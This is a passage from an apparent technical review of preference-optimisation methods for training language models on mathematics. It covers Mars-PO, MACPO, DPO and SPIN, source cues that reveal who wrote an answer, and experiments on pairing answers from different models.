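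Mars-PO could adopt Setlur and colleagues' version with few changes. It would keep the pooled solution as the chosen answer and cut off the learner's wrong solution after the first step from which the learner could not recover. This would take a lot more compute, because sampling five continuations from each step of an eight-step solution would add 40 samples for every wrong answer.

### Negatives from a misbehaving copy

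In *MACPO*, the closest relative of Mars-PO outside mathematics, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue explicitly for using a learner's own negatives. They studied how weaker models could help train a stronger one to be helpful and harmless. Their three weak teachers had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the strong student was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The teachers and the student learn from each other's good answers. Lyu and colleagues call these positives unfamiliar, because another model wrote them, and pair them with familiar negatives from the learner's own side.

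They hypothesise that models with different knowledge have different bad habits, so a model benefits most from training against its own. But their negatives come from a second copy of each model, fine-tuned to behave badly, rather than from the model's spontaneous failures. They train the teachers' copies directly on bad behaviour and the student's copy on the bad teachers' answers. The same fixed copies supply the rejected answers in every round, even as the models in training improve.

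A separate reward model scored the student's answers on three sets of conversations. The student's average score rose from 59.5 after one round to 67.9 after three. The best competing method, in which a model rates its own answers, peaked at 56.6. Human judges also preferred MACPO's answers to those of the three competing methods they were shown. With only one teacher, the student's scores began to fall after the second round. Lyu and colleagues credit the more varied positives from three teachers with preventing this decline.

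Lyu and colleagues also ran the kind of test that Mars-PO lacks, replacing the student's own negatives with those of the weak teachers. The student's scores dropped substantially on both helpfulness and harmlessness, though the drop is shown only as curves, without exact numbers. This is the most direct evidence for using the learner's own negatives, but the swap changed more than how familiar the negatives were to the student. The replacements came from models about a tenth of the student's size and may have been cruder or easier to tell from good answers. It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to mathematics, where a rejected answer fails because of a particular mistake rather than its general manner.

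### Negatives made without the learner

Negatives that the learner did not write can still help with reasoning. In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) trained three small models on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (unrelated to the science questions called ARC) and similar collections. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

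The chosen answer is the correct grid, and a program makes the rejected one, which is meant to be a plausible near miss. The program might shift the correct grid, thin out its shapes or swap some of its cells. For some puzzles, it instead reverses part of the rule or runs a version of the rule that GPT-5.4 has edited.

DPO on these pairs raised scores by an average of 2.5 points over supervised training alone across six collections. That figure somewhat overstates the gain because it uses the best-scoring kind of negative for each model and collection. Taken separately, the four kinds of change to the grid raised scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points on average.

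The best kind of negative varied from model to model, which Yang, Li and Wang suggest may reflect differences in the models' typical errors. In one puzzle that the Llama model learned to solve, the program's changes resembled the model's own tendency to leave some regions unfilled. This fits the case for using a model's own errors as negatives, but the study did not include any. The edited rules gave a slightly worse result with 200 edited puzzles than with 100 or 400, which Yang, Li and Wang attribute to GPT-5.4 repeating the same few kinds of edit. The difference is between two and four puzzles out of 400, so it may be chance.

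The system generates several candidate grids and uses the model's probabilities to select one. After training, it solved 4.6 more puzzles per collection on average, 2.2 because it generated more correct candidates and 2.4 because it selected correct candidates it had previously passed over. Training against a rejected grid that the model would never have produced could help with selection. Lou and colleagues tested each agent on one answer per problem, so their results would not show whether Mars-PO improved selection.

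### When the errors run out

A strong agent makes so few errors that correct solutions marked wrong for their format can form a large share of its negatives. The answer check marks a solution wrong if it can't find a final answer in the required format. If 1% of an agent's answers were correct but badly formatted, they would make up about 2% of the negatives for Llama on MATH, where it gets about half the problems wrong, but 23% for Qwen on GSM8K, where it gets 4.4% wrong. Training against these answers may raise the agent's score by teaching it to format its answers properly, but it also makes sound reasoning less likely. A program could prevent this by discarding answers in which it finds no final result.

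Mistakes in the answer key would do more damage. If the key is wrong, the answer check rejects every correct solution and accepts only those that reach the same wrong answer. Mars-PO would then pair a wrong chosen answer with a correct rejected one, and most of the correct answers it rejected would come from strong agents.

Lou and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 after the first round to get more wrong answers. Suppose a solution has 20 points at which the agent, at temperature 1, gives the right token a probability of 98% and a wrong one 2%. At 0.8, about 14% of its solutions would contain at least one such mistake. At 1.2, 54% would. Lou and colleagues tested the agent at 0, where none would. Many of the extra negatives are therefore mistakes that the agent would not have made on the test.

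Lowering the probability of such slips probably does little harm. The squeezing effect moves probability to the most likely token, which for a strong agent is usually correct. But the agent would have chosen that token anyway, so its test score hardly changes. This may partly explain why Qwen gained only 0.3 points on MATH. To raise its score, Qwen would need to train on problems where its most likely answer is wrong, and those errors also appear at low temperatures.

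Setlur and colleagues found a related limit in a small path-finding task. Negatives helped a lightly trained model but did nothing for one trained until it memorised the examples. The overtrained model reproduced the training solutions so reliably that sampling from it no longer exposed its weak steps. Qwen may be in a similar position on GSM8K and MATH, since Lou and colleagues believe their agents had already trained extensively on both. They blame this earlier training for the lost accuracy from DPO on own pairs, which they describe as severe overfitting. But Mars-PO uses the same problems and also takes its negatives from the learner, so overfitting to the learner's errors cannot by itself explain why Mars-PO gained accuracy while DPO on own pairs lost it.

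## When the label can be read from the source

In Mars-PO, the model being trained writes all of its rejected answers but only some of its chosen ones. A source cue, which is a feature that reveals who wrote an answer, such as a habit of using numbered lists, therefore predicts the label regardless of correctness. The model can reduce its loss by favouring other models' style instead of correct mathematics.

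### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derived a formula for datasets in which one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer. Take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bold text, and a classifier that sees nothing else. If only one answer in a pair has the feature, the classifier picks that answer as the chosen one. If both or neither have it, the classifier guesses. Suppose the first model uses the feature with probability *p_c* and the second with probability *p_r*, independently of each other. The classifier's accuracy is then

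$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r)$$

If the feature is more common in the rejected answers, the classifier picks the answer without it instead. This gives the general result, their Proposition 1:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the feature appears in 90% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, then in 72% of pairs only the chosen answer has it. The classifier guesses on another 26% and gets half of those right, so its accuracy is 85% regardless of how many pairs are collected.

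A feature can also predict the label even if both models use it equally often on average. Suppose one model uses bold text more often in algebra, and the other uses it more often in geometry by the same amount. The difference is zero over the whole dataset but large within each subject, and the learner can infer the subject from the problem. Curci and colleagues prove that the same formula holds within any group of prompts.

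The cue weakens when both sides of the pairs come from a varied pool and only quality determines the label. A model that often uses bold text then writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, so the differences partly cancel. The accuracy of predicting the label from a feature like this becomes ½ plus half the size of the average difference. That difference is zero if the feature is unrelated to quality. But if better models tend to write longer answers, length still predicts the label, however large the pool is.

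### The cue in Mars-PO

*DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets partly by whether the two answers in a pair share a source. Mars-PO produces both kinds of pair, because some of the pooled answers are the learner's own. Curci and colleagues don't consider this case, but a small extension of their formula would cover it.

Suppose that a share *r* of a learner's positives are its own. It uses some feature with probability *p_own*, whether its answer is right or wrong, and the other agents' positives have the feature with probability *p_others*. A chosen answer then has the feature with probability *r* *p_own* + (1 − *r*) *p_others*, and a rejected answer has it with probability *p_own*. Subtracting one from the other gives

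$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-r)\,|p_{\text{others}} - p_{\text{own}}|$$

The table uses *p_others* = 0.9 and *p_own* = 0.2. Its last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that always recognises the learner's writing. It would be right whenever another agent wrote the chosen answer and would guess at random in all other cases, so its accuracy is 1 − *r*/2.

| Share of positives that are the learner's own | Accuracy from one feature | Accuracy from knowing the author |
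|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 1/3 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding more agents could make the cue stronger. Going from three agents to ten, all contributing equally to the pool, cuts each learner's share from a third to a tenth. If the new agents write like the existing ones, this raises accuracy from 0.73 to 0.82. More varied agents might bring the average use of bold text closer to the learner's, but the learner probably has other habits that set it apart, and several weak features combined can identify an author quite well. The cancellation in Curci and colleagues' result happens because models appear on both sides, whereas extra positives don't put any other model on the rejected side.

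The share also varies by problem. If the learner never solved a problem, all the positives for that problem come from other agents, and the accuracy is 0.85 regardless of the average share. The cue is therefore strongest on the problems where the learner depends most on the pool.

The strength of the cue also varies between agents. If Qwen supplies most of the pool, the cue is weak in Qwen's own pairs and strong in Llama's and DeepSeek's. Llama gained more than the others, so a strong cue evidently doesn't prevent a large gain, though some of that gain may come from formatting.

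Style may be related to correctness, although the formula assumes the two are independent. Long, rambling solutions are probably wrong more often, which would make length predictive of correctness even when one model writes both answers. The ranker could also add a cue if it prefers answers in a particular style. But Lou and colleagues instructed all the agents to follow a specific answer format, which should have removed one obvious difference between them. They report no analysis of style, and nobody else seems to have measured the cue in Mars-PO's data.

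### What DPO does with a difference in style

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested a purely stylistic difference. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and trained it with DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two.

The average number of headings rose to 81.1, with the model making nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed at 6.1. Supervised training on the three-heading answers lowered it to 4.4. DPO therefore pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, far past anything in the data, rather than teaching it to copy the chosen answers.

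The two answers in a Mars-PO pair differ in correctness as well as style, so the model can reduce its loss by learning either. But style is probably easier to learn, and learning it can greatly weaken the training signal for correctness. If style alone raises a pair's margin to 3, the pair's weight in the update falls from 0.5 to about 0.05.

### Experiments with fixed pairs of models

Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset in which many models wrote the answers and a language model judge labeled them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers, so that Qwen3-4B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. They then trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version of the dataset and tested them on seven benchmarks.

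The original data raised all six average scores, by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The fixed pair raised three of them by 0.2 to 1.6 points and lowered the other three by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Four other fixed pairs also gave much smaller gains than the original data in most cases.

Formatting was enough to tell many of the chosen answers from the rejected ones. For two fixed pairs, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 features of solutions to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. A simple classifier trained on these features scored a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair and 100% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

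Length was another strong cue in some of the data. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. Pairs written by Olmo 2 models had almost no difference in length, but most learners still did worse when trained on them than on the original data. Curci and colleagues also used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length to reduce length bias.

During training, the proportion of pairs that the learners ordered correctly was about 27% higher with fixed pairs than with the original data. Curci and colleagues interpret this as the models exploiting cues, since better ordering did not bring better benchmark scores. That is plausible, but the original pairs may simply have been harder to order because the judge's labels were less consistent.

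They tested whether using answers from a more varied set of models would help, rather than changing the stylistic features directly, because the relevant features differ between kinds of prompt and nobody could list them all in advance. They divided nine models into three tiers by their scores on three benchmarks, sampled two tiers for each pair, and labelled the answer from the higher tier as chosen, without using a judge. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

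| Learner | Many models, with a judge | One fixed pair (mean of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Using responses from a more varied set of models helped three of the four trained models, but the improvement came mostly from IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. For Qwen1.5-4B, IFEval rose by 9.1 points while the average of the other six benchmarks fell by 0.9. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks used to set the tiers, so the pairs favoured models that do well on it. This may explain the gain just as well as the variety does.

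The nine-model data showed no sign of a benefit for mathematics. Averaged over the four learners, it changed scores by +0.2 points on MATH-500 and −0.2 on GSM8K, compared with +0.7 and +0.3 for the fixed pairs. These differences are well within the noise. The experiment also only partly satisfies the conditions of the theory, because only the three middle models wrote both chosen and rejected answers. The top-tier models always wrote chosen answers, and the bottom-tier models always wrote rejected ones.

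### Safety training on a model's own answers

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of pairs, using the same 10,000 prompts for each. They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general knowledge and commonsense reasoning, then repeated the comparison with safety prompts. They measured safety by how often a model gave a seriously harmful response to 100 requests designed to elicit one, as judged by GPT-4o. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

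| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | General tasks, average | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's best | Learner's worst | 58% | 16% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 58% | 26% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 58% | 30% |
| Larger models | Learner | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | Learner | 58% | 56% |
| Preferred answer in the original dataset | Learner | 57% | 64% |

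The source of the pairs made little difference to the general tasks but a large difference to safety, where pairs with an outside answer chosen and the learner's answer rejected did worst. With only 100 requests, the gap between 16% and 26% for this one model could be chance, but pairs written entirely by the learner gave the lowest attack success for all six models.

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen and rejected answers almost perfectly. The loss fell much more slowly on the learner's own pairs. Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that answers too hard to separate may not differ enough in safety to teach the model anything.

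If an obvious cue caused the problem, removing it should lower attack success. Wang and colleagues tried this on the pairs that contrast the dataset's preferred answer with the learner's. Attack success was 51% before any change, 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. Chance could explain all of these differences. Either the learner used subtler cues or something else caused the problem.

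These results probably overstate the risk to Mars-PO. Nothing guaranteed that GPT-4o's answer was safer than the learner's, and if both models refused a request, the learner could learn only how GPT-4o writes refusals. In Mars-PO, the answer check ensures that one final answer is correct and the other is wrong, so the learner can learn from that difference as well as from the cue. None of the general tasks required worked solutions to mathematics problems, so the lack of a difference on those tasks doesn't show that there would be none in Mars-PO.

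### Fixed pairs that worked

The best argument against worrying about source cues is that some datasets work very well even though one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues propose the delta learning hypothesis, which is that a model can improve from the difference in quality between two answers even if it could have written a better answer than either. In their main experiment, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been through supervised training but not preference training, on pairs with chosen answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and rejected answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They compared this with training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which draws on much larger models and has labels from GPT-4o.

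| Training | MATH | GSM8K | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 42.6 | 84.2 | 63.0 |

In the Qwen pairs, knowing which model wrote a response is enough to predict its label perfectly, but training on these pairs worked as well as training on data from many models. The chosen answers also did not need to be better than the learner's own. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones, the learner's GSM8K accuracy rose to 81.5%, although the 3B model itself scores only 75.7%.

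There was also no check on whether the chosen answers were correct. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) built similar pairs from larger and smaller models and compared the labels with known answers. In reasoning pairs with exactly one correct answer, the larger model had given it only about 66% of the time. Mars-PO's labels should be much more reliable, which may help it overcome a stronger cue.

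Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the Mars-PO agents, to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, and separately with the preference reversed. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 in the first case and fell to 63.2 in the second. By Proposition 1, the cue is equally strong in both directions, so its strength alone cannot explain the difference. The effect is small, though. On MATH, the score went from 43.0% to 43.5% in the first case and 42.3% in the second.

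Their theoretical argument uses a much simpler model, in which the answers are single yes-or-no labels. Training helps if the difference in quality between the two sources outweighs the errors in their labels that reinforce the learner's existing errors. Such reinforcement is rare when there are many dimensions and the sources are unrelated. But these labels have no style, and Mars-PO's rejected answers come from the learner itself rather than from an unrelated source. The theorem therefore explains why weak answers can help, but it does not show that a source cue is harmless.

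These results are hard to reconcile with those of Curci and colleagues. Both studies used pairs from a larger and a smaller model of the same family. Geng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT on their Qwen pairs and raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than the original Olmo 2 preference data did. Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version on five fixed pairs and found an average change of −0.1 points, compared with +4.8 for its original data. The larger learner may have been better at detecting the difference in quality, but the benchmarks, the training settings and the models that wrote the pairs also differed.

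The Allen Institute for AI adopted Geng and colleagues' approach for its open model Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the AIME 2025 score of a development version of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 58.8% to 66.3%, while supervised training on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 52.8%. The final version also improved on AIME after preference training, but its MATH score fell from 94.4% to 92.4%.

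For a second model, which answers without long reasoning, the developers also used pairs from a varied set of models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The average score rose from 51.9 to 57.6 with the fixed pair, 57.4 with the judged pairs, and 60.4 with both. On MATH, adding the judged pairs to the fixed pair raised the score only from 79.1% to 80.0%. Using a wider variety of models again seems to have helped mostly outside mathematics.

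The quality gap matters in these experiments, but researchers disagree about why. Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit of a large gap mainly to better chosen answers. Geng and colleagues found that better chosen answers add little once they are about as good as the learner's own. Across their 21 combinations of Qwen models, performance improved until the gap reached about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two combinations made the learner worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones, so the training may have pushed the learner away from answers better than its own.

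### How much correctness contributes

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the delta learning hypothesis on mathematical reasoning with Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. In one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected ones, with no check for correctness. In the other, the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote both answers, and a program selected a correct and an incorrect one for each pair. Both datasets improved the learner's mathematics by similar amounts, even though the first, in which an answer's source indicates its label, came from weaker models and had less reliable labels.

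They then tested how much correctness matters without a source cue. One model wrote all the answers to the same 3,500 problems, and they trained the learner on pairs with every combination of right and wrong. The learner scored about 71.1% before training. Training it to prefer right answers over wrong ones gave the best score, 73.0%, and training it to prefer wrong answers over other wrong answers gave the worst, 71.9%. Even training it to prefer wrong answers over right ones improved the score.

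A small gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned from the correctness of its training answers. DeepSeek's gain of 2.3 points on MATH from Mars-PO is not much larger than the gains in this experiment. Llama's gain of 7.4 points is harder to dismiss this way, but Llama had more room to improve than the model Lee and colleagues trained.

Lee and colleagues also kept the 3-billion-parameter model on the rejected side and used increasingly strong models on the chosen side. Mathematics scores barely changed, while science and programming scores improved steadily. A judge model rated the stronger models' reasoning higher on every measure, so the chosen responses did get better. Lee and colleagues suggest that the learner was already too good at mathematics to gain much more. If so, a weak agent such as Llama might still benefit from better positives.

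### Ways to weaken the cue

The simplest remedy is to reserve some of each agent's pairs for its own correct answers. Even a small share could have a large effect late in training. Suppose a tenth of the pairs contain the learner's own correct answers, and style has raised the margin on all the others to 3 while leaving these at 0. The pairs with the learner's own correct answers then have a weight of 0.5 each and the rest about 0.05, so this tenth accounts for more than half of the total weight. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on general instructions, removing the learner's own chosen answers also did far more harm than removing other models' answers. But this remedy can't help with problems the learner never solves.

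For those problems, the learner could rewrite another agent's solution in its own words. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) took a similar approach to safety training. It compared refusals written by people with refusals the model was prompted to write, and chose the model's own for its preference data. In mathematics, an answer check could discard rewrites that reach the wrong result. It would not catch rewrites that copy the correct final answer after muddled reasoning, so some of the new positives would be worse than the solutions they replace.

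Another option is to take some of the rejected answers from the other agents. If a share *s* of the negatives comes from them, and their right and wrong answers have the same style, the accuracy becomes

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|1-r-s|\,|p_{\text{others}} - p_{\text{own}}|$$

With the same probabilities as before, this gives:

| Share of negatives from other agents | A third of positives are the learner's own | A tenth of positives are the learner's own |
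|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 1/3 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

To remove the cue completely, the other agents must write the same share of the negatives as of the positives. With three equal contributors, that means replacing two thirds of the learner's own errors with errors from the other two. The replacements would contain more text to which the learner assigns low probability, which strengthens the squeezing effect. The formula also treats the other agents as if they all wrote alike. If Qwen supplied most of the positives and DeepSeek most of the added negatives, Llama could still learn to favour Qwen's style. Taking both answers in a pair from the same agent would prevent this, but strong agents make too few mistakes to supply many such pairs.

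Developers can also try to match the style of the two answers directly. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, the number of headings hardly changed when both answers had the same number, so matching a known feature does stop DPO from exaggerating it. But it is hard to know which features to match, as the failed controls in Wang and colleagues' experiment illustrate. Matching can also remove something useful. For the chat portion of their data, the Olmo 3 developers kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens in length. The model trained on these pairs wrote more concisely but scored lower on AIME and MATH, though it did better after later reinforcement learning. Length is not purely a matter of style in mathematics, because longer answers often contain more working.

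One could also choose pairs with a large difference in reasoning. Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate how well each step followed from the one before. On harder mathematics problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in this rating worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Selecting pairs this way might make reasoning count for more relative to style, but it requires many calls to a judge, and the judge's ratings may also depend on style.

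Before trying any of these, one could check whether a trained Mars-PO agent relies on the cue. The test would use problems outside the training set and pair the agent's own correct answers with wrong answers from other agents, so that a preference based on style would favor the wrong answer. If training has raised the log-ratios of the wrong answers above those of the correct ones, the agent has learned more about who wrote an answer than about whether it is right. The test requires no further training, only new samples and the probabilities that the agent assigns to them before and after Mars-PO.

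## Pairs from one model: best-of-n and self-play

A model can be trained on preference pairs without using other agents. It can generate both answers itself, or a dataset can supply the chosen one. Both approaches are simpler than Mars-PO, so pooling answers from several agents is justified only if it gives better results or does something the simpler approaches cannot.

### Three sets of pairs for one problem

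Best-of-*n* pairs come from sampling one model *n* times and pairing a good sample with a bad one. In mathematics, checking the answers against a key usually determines which samples are good. Where there is no answer key, a reward model scores the samples, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the pair.

Self-play pairs a preferred reference answer from a dataset with a rejected answer generated by the current model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as SPIN. The name comes from a game in which the new model learns to distinguish reference answers from those of its previous version. After each round, the new model generates the rejected answers for the next round.

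If *C_k* and *W_k* are agent *k*'s correct and wrong answers, and *y\** is the reference solution, the two kinds of pairs are

$$D_k^{\text{best-of-}n}(x) \subseteq C_k(x) \times W_k(x), \qquad D_k^{\text{self-play}}(x) = \{y^*\} \times \big(C_k(x) \cup W_k(x)\big)$$

SPIN does not check answers, so its rejected answers include the learner's correct ones as well as its mistakes. The table uses the earlier example, in which agents A, B and C each gave four answers to one problem.

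| Agent | Correct | Wrong | Mars-PO pairs | Best-of-n pairs | Self-play pairs | Self-play pairs that reject a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Like pooling, self-play gives C something to learn from, but only if someone has written out a solution. For A, three of the four pairs train the model to make a correct solution less likely. An answer check would remove these pairs, and the remaining ones would resemble Mars-PO's, with correct solutions coming from the textbook instead of the other agents.

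### Where self-play stops

SPIN's loss, in the version Chen and colleagues tested, is the DPO loss with the previous round's model as the reference. They call the drift constant λ instead of β. If training minimised the loss perfectly, the next model would be

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where *p_t* is the current model and *p_data* is the distribution of reference answers. Suppose the learner solves a problem by algebra half the time and by trial and error the other half, while the reference solutions use algebra 60% of the time. With λ at 1, the next model would use algebra exactly 60% of the time. With λ at 0.1, a common setting for β, it would use algebra 98% of the time. Real training stops well short of the minimum, but the formula shows why DPO can exaggerate a small difference between the two sides,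 as it did with section headings. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger λ keeps training stable as the model approaches the data.

Once the learner's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers, the ratio is 1 and the learner stops changing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed target limits how well the learner can perform. Best-of-n pairs have no such target, because any route to the right answer passes the answer check.

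Their experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with OpenAI's models. They took 50,000 of its prompts and used the existing replies as the chosen answers. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second added 1.3, and later gains shrank towards zero. Further supervised training on the full dataset added less than 1 point.

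Chen and colleagues also report an improvement of more than 10% on GSM8K, which is surprising because the training used general conversations and did not check answers. The model may have improved more at laying out answers than at mathematics, so this is weak evidence about self-play with worked solutions.

The theorem from Pan and colleagues fits self-play better than it fits Mars-PO, because the rejected answers in self-play are an unfiltered sample of the learner's output. The theorem predicts that self-play will resemble supervised training on the reference answers. SPIN did better than supervised training, perhaps because it keeps each batch of rejected answers for a whole round, while the theorem assumes that the learner constantly generates new ones.

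### Four rounds on a model's own answers

The best early evidence for training a model on its own pairs in mathematics comes from Pang and colleagues, whose recipe Mars-PO adapts. They applied it to Llama-2-70B-Chat, a general-purpose model from 2023. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Supervised, own correct answers | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
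| DPO without the NLL term | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO plus NLL, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | | |

No other model contributed solutions, but GSM8K's human-written solutions were used where the model had none. The 26-point gain on GSM8K is far larger than any in Mars-PO, but the model also had far more room to improve.

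On MATH, the first round scored only 0.9 points higher than supervised training on the same correct answers, which is within the noise. The rejected answers seem to have mattered much more on GSM8K, where the difference was 7.9 points.

Sampling again after each round probably helped too. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy to 74.8%, but a second round with new samples raised it to 78.0%.

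Pang and colleagues' voting results give little sign that training a model on its own answers makes those answers all alike. If the samples had become nearly identical, voting would have stopped helping. Before training, a vote over 32 samples raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 70.7%, which removed about a third of the errors. After four rounds of training, a vote raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.7%, which removed slightly more than a third.

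### Why own pairs failed in the Mars-PO comparison

The same kind of pairs lowered Llama's MATH score by 7.3 points in the experiments of Lou and colleagues, who attribute the drop to the agents' earlier training on such problems. This explanation is somewhat plausible, because the weakest Mars-PO agent started at 85.6% on GSM8K, while Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 55.6%. A model that has already learned most of what it can from these problems may gain little from more training on them and still learn undesirable behavior.

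But DeepSeek had also trained on these datasets and lost almost nothing, while the less specialised Llama lost far more.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the same Llama model improved on all three tests after training on its own pairs, which is more direct evidence against the explanation. NuminaMath and AMC23 in the table are also sets of math problems.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
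|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO, all answers from the starting model | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, new answers every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, new answers at every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The best DPO run gained 11.5 points on MATH-500 without using another model's answers. Mars-PO raised the same model's score on the full MATH test from 50.4% to 57.8%. The two gains are only roughly comparable, because the test conditions differed and the runs on the model's own pairs drew on about 260,000 training problems instead of 7,500. Still, the DPO result shows that this model was not too heavily tuned to learn from its own pairs.

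Training length may be part of the answer. Pang and colleagues stopped each round after at most 5,000 updates, less than one and a half passes over their pairs, and used 1,000 held-out problems to choose the stopping point. Lou and colleagues made three full passes. With 15 pairs for each of 7,500 MATH problems and 16 pairs per update, they ran as many as 21,000 updates, and they do not mention choosing a stopping point. If the own-pair runs used the same settings, they could have continued long after the model began to get worse.

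Overtraining alone cannot explain the result, since the Mars-PO runs used those settings too and improved. For overtraining to be the cause, pooled pairs would have to tolerate long training better than own pairs do, which is possible, but nobody has tested it. A simple way to test it would be to save the own-pair model every few hundred updates and plot its accuracy.

The strength of DPO's drift penalty seems a less likely cause. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), varying it from 0.01 to 1.0 changed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks by at most 1.4 points.

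Training on a model's own pairs doesn't always help much, however. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model for five supervised rounds on its own solutions, keeping only those that passed step-by-step checks. The model reached 91.0% on GSM8K, and adding DPO raised this to 91.2%, a difference of about three problems.

Those pairs were unusual in that both solutions reached the right answer, but only the chosen one had passed every check. The final DPO loss was 0.684, hardly below the 0.693 at which training starts, so the model had barely learned to separate them. The result is therefore weak evidence about pairs of right and wrong answers, but it suggests that DPO has difficulty learning the difference between sound and unsound working when the final answers agree.

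### When fresh samples matter

Whether a learner should train on its own responses depends partly on how likely it already is to produce a good one. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this with tasks in which they could control which responses were best. One task rewarded the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely produced, while another rewarded responses of about average length, which it produced often.

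Fresh samples from the current model helped considerably when the best responses were rare, but made almost no difference when those responses were common. Pushing down bad responses also helped mainly when the best responses were rare. In that case, DPO beat supervised training on the chosen responses, and DPO on fresh samples did best of all. When the best responses were common, DPO and supervised training did about equally well.

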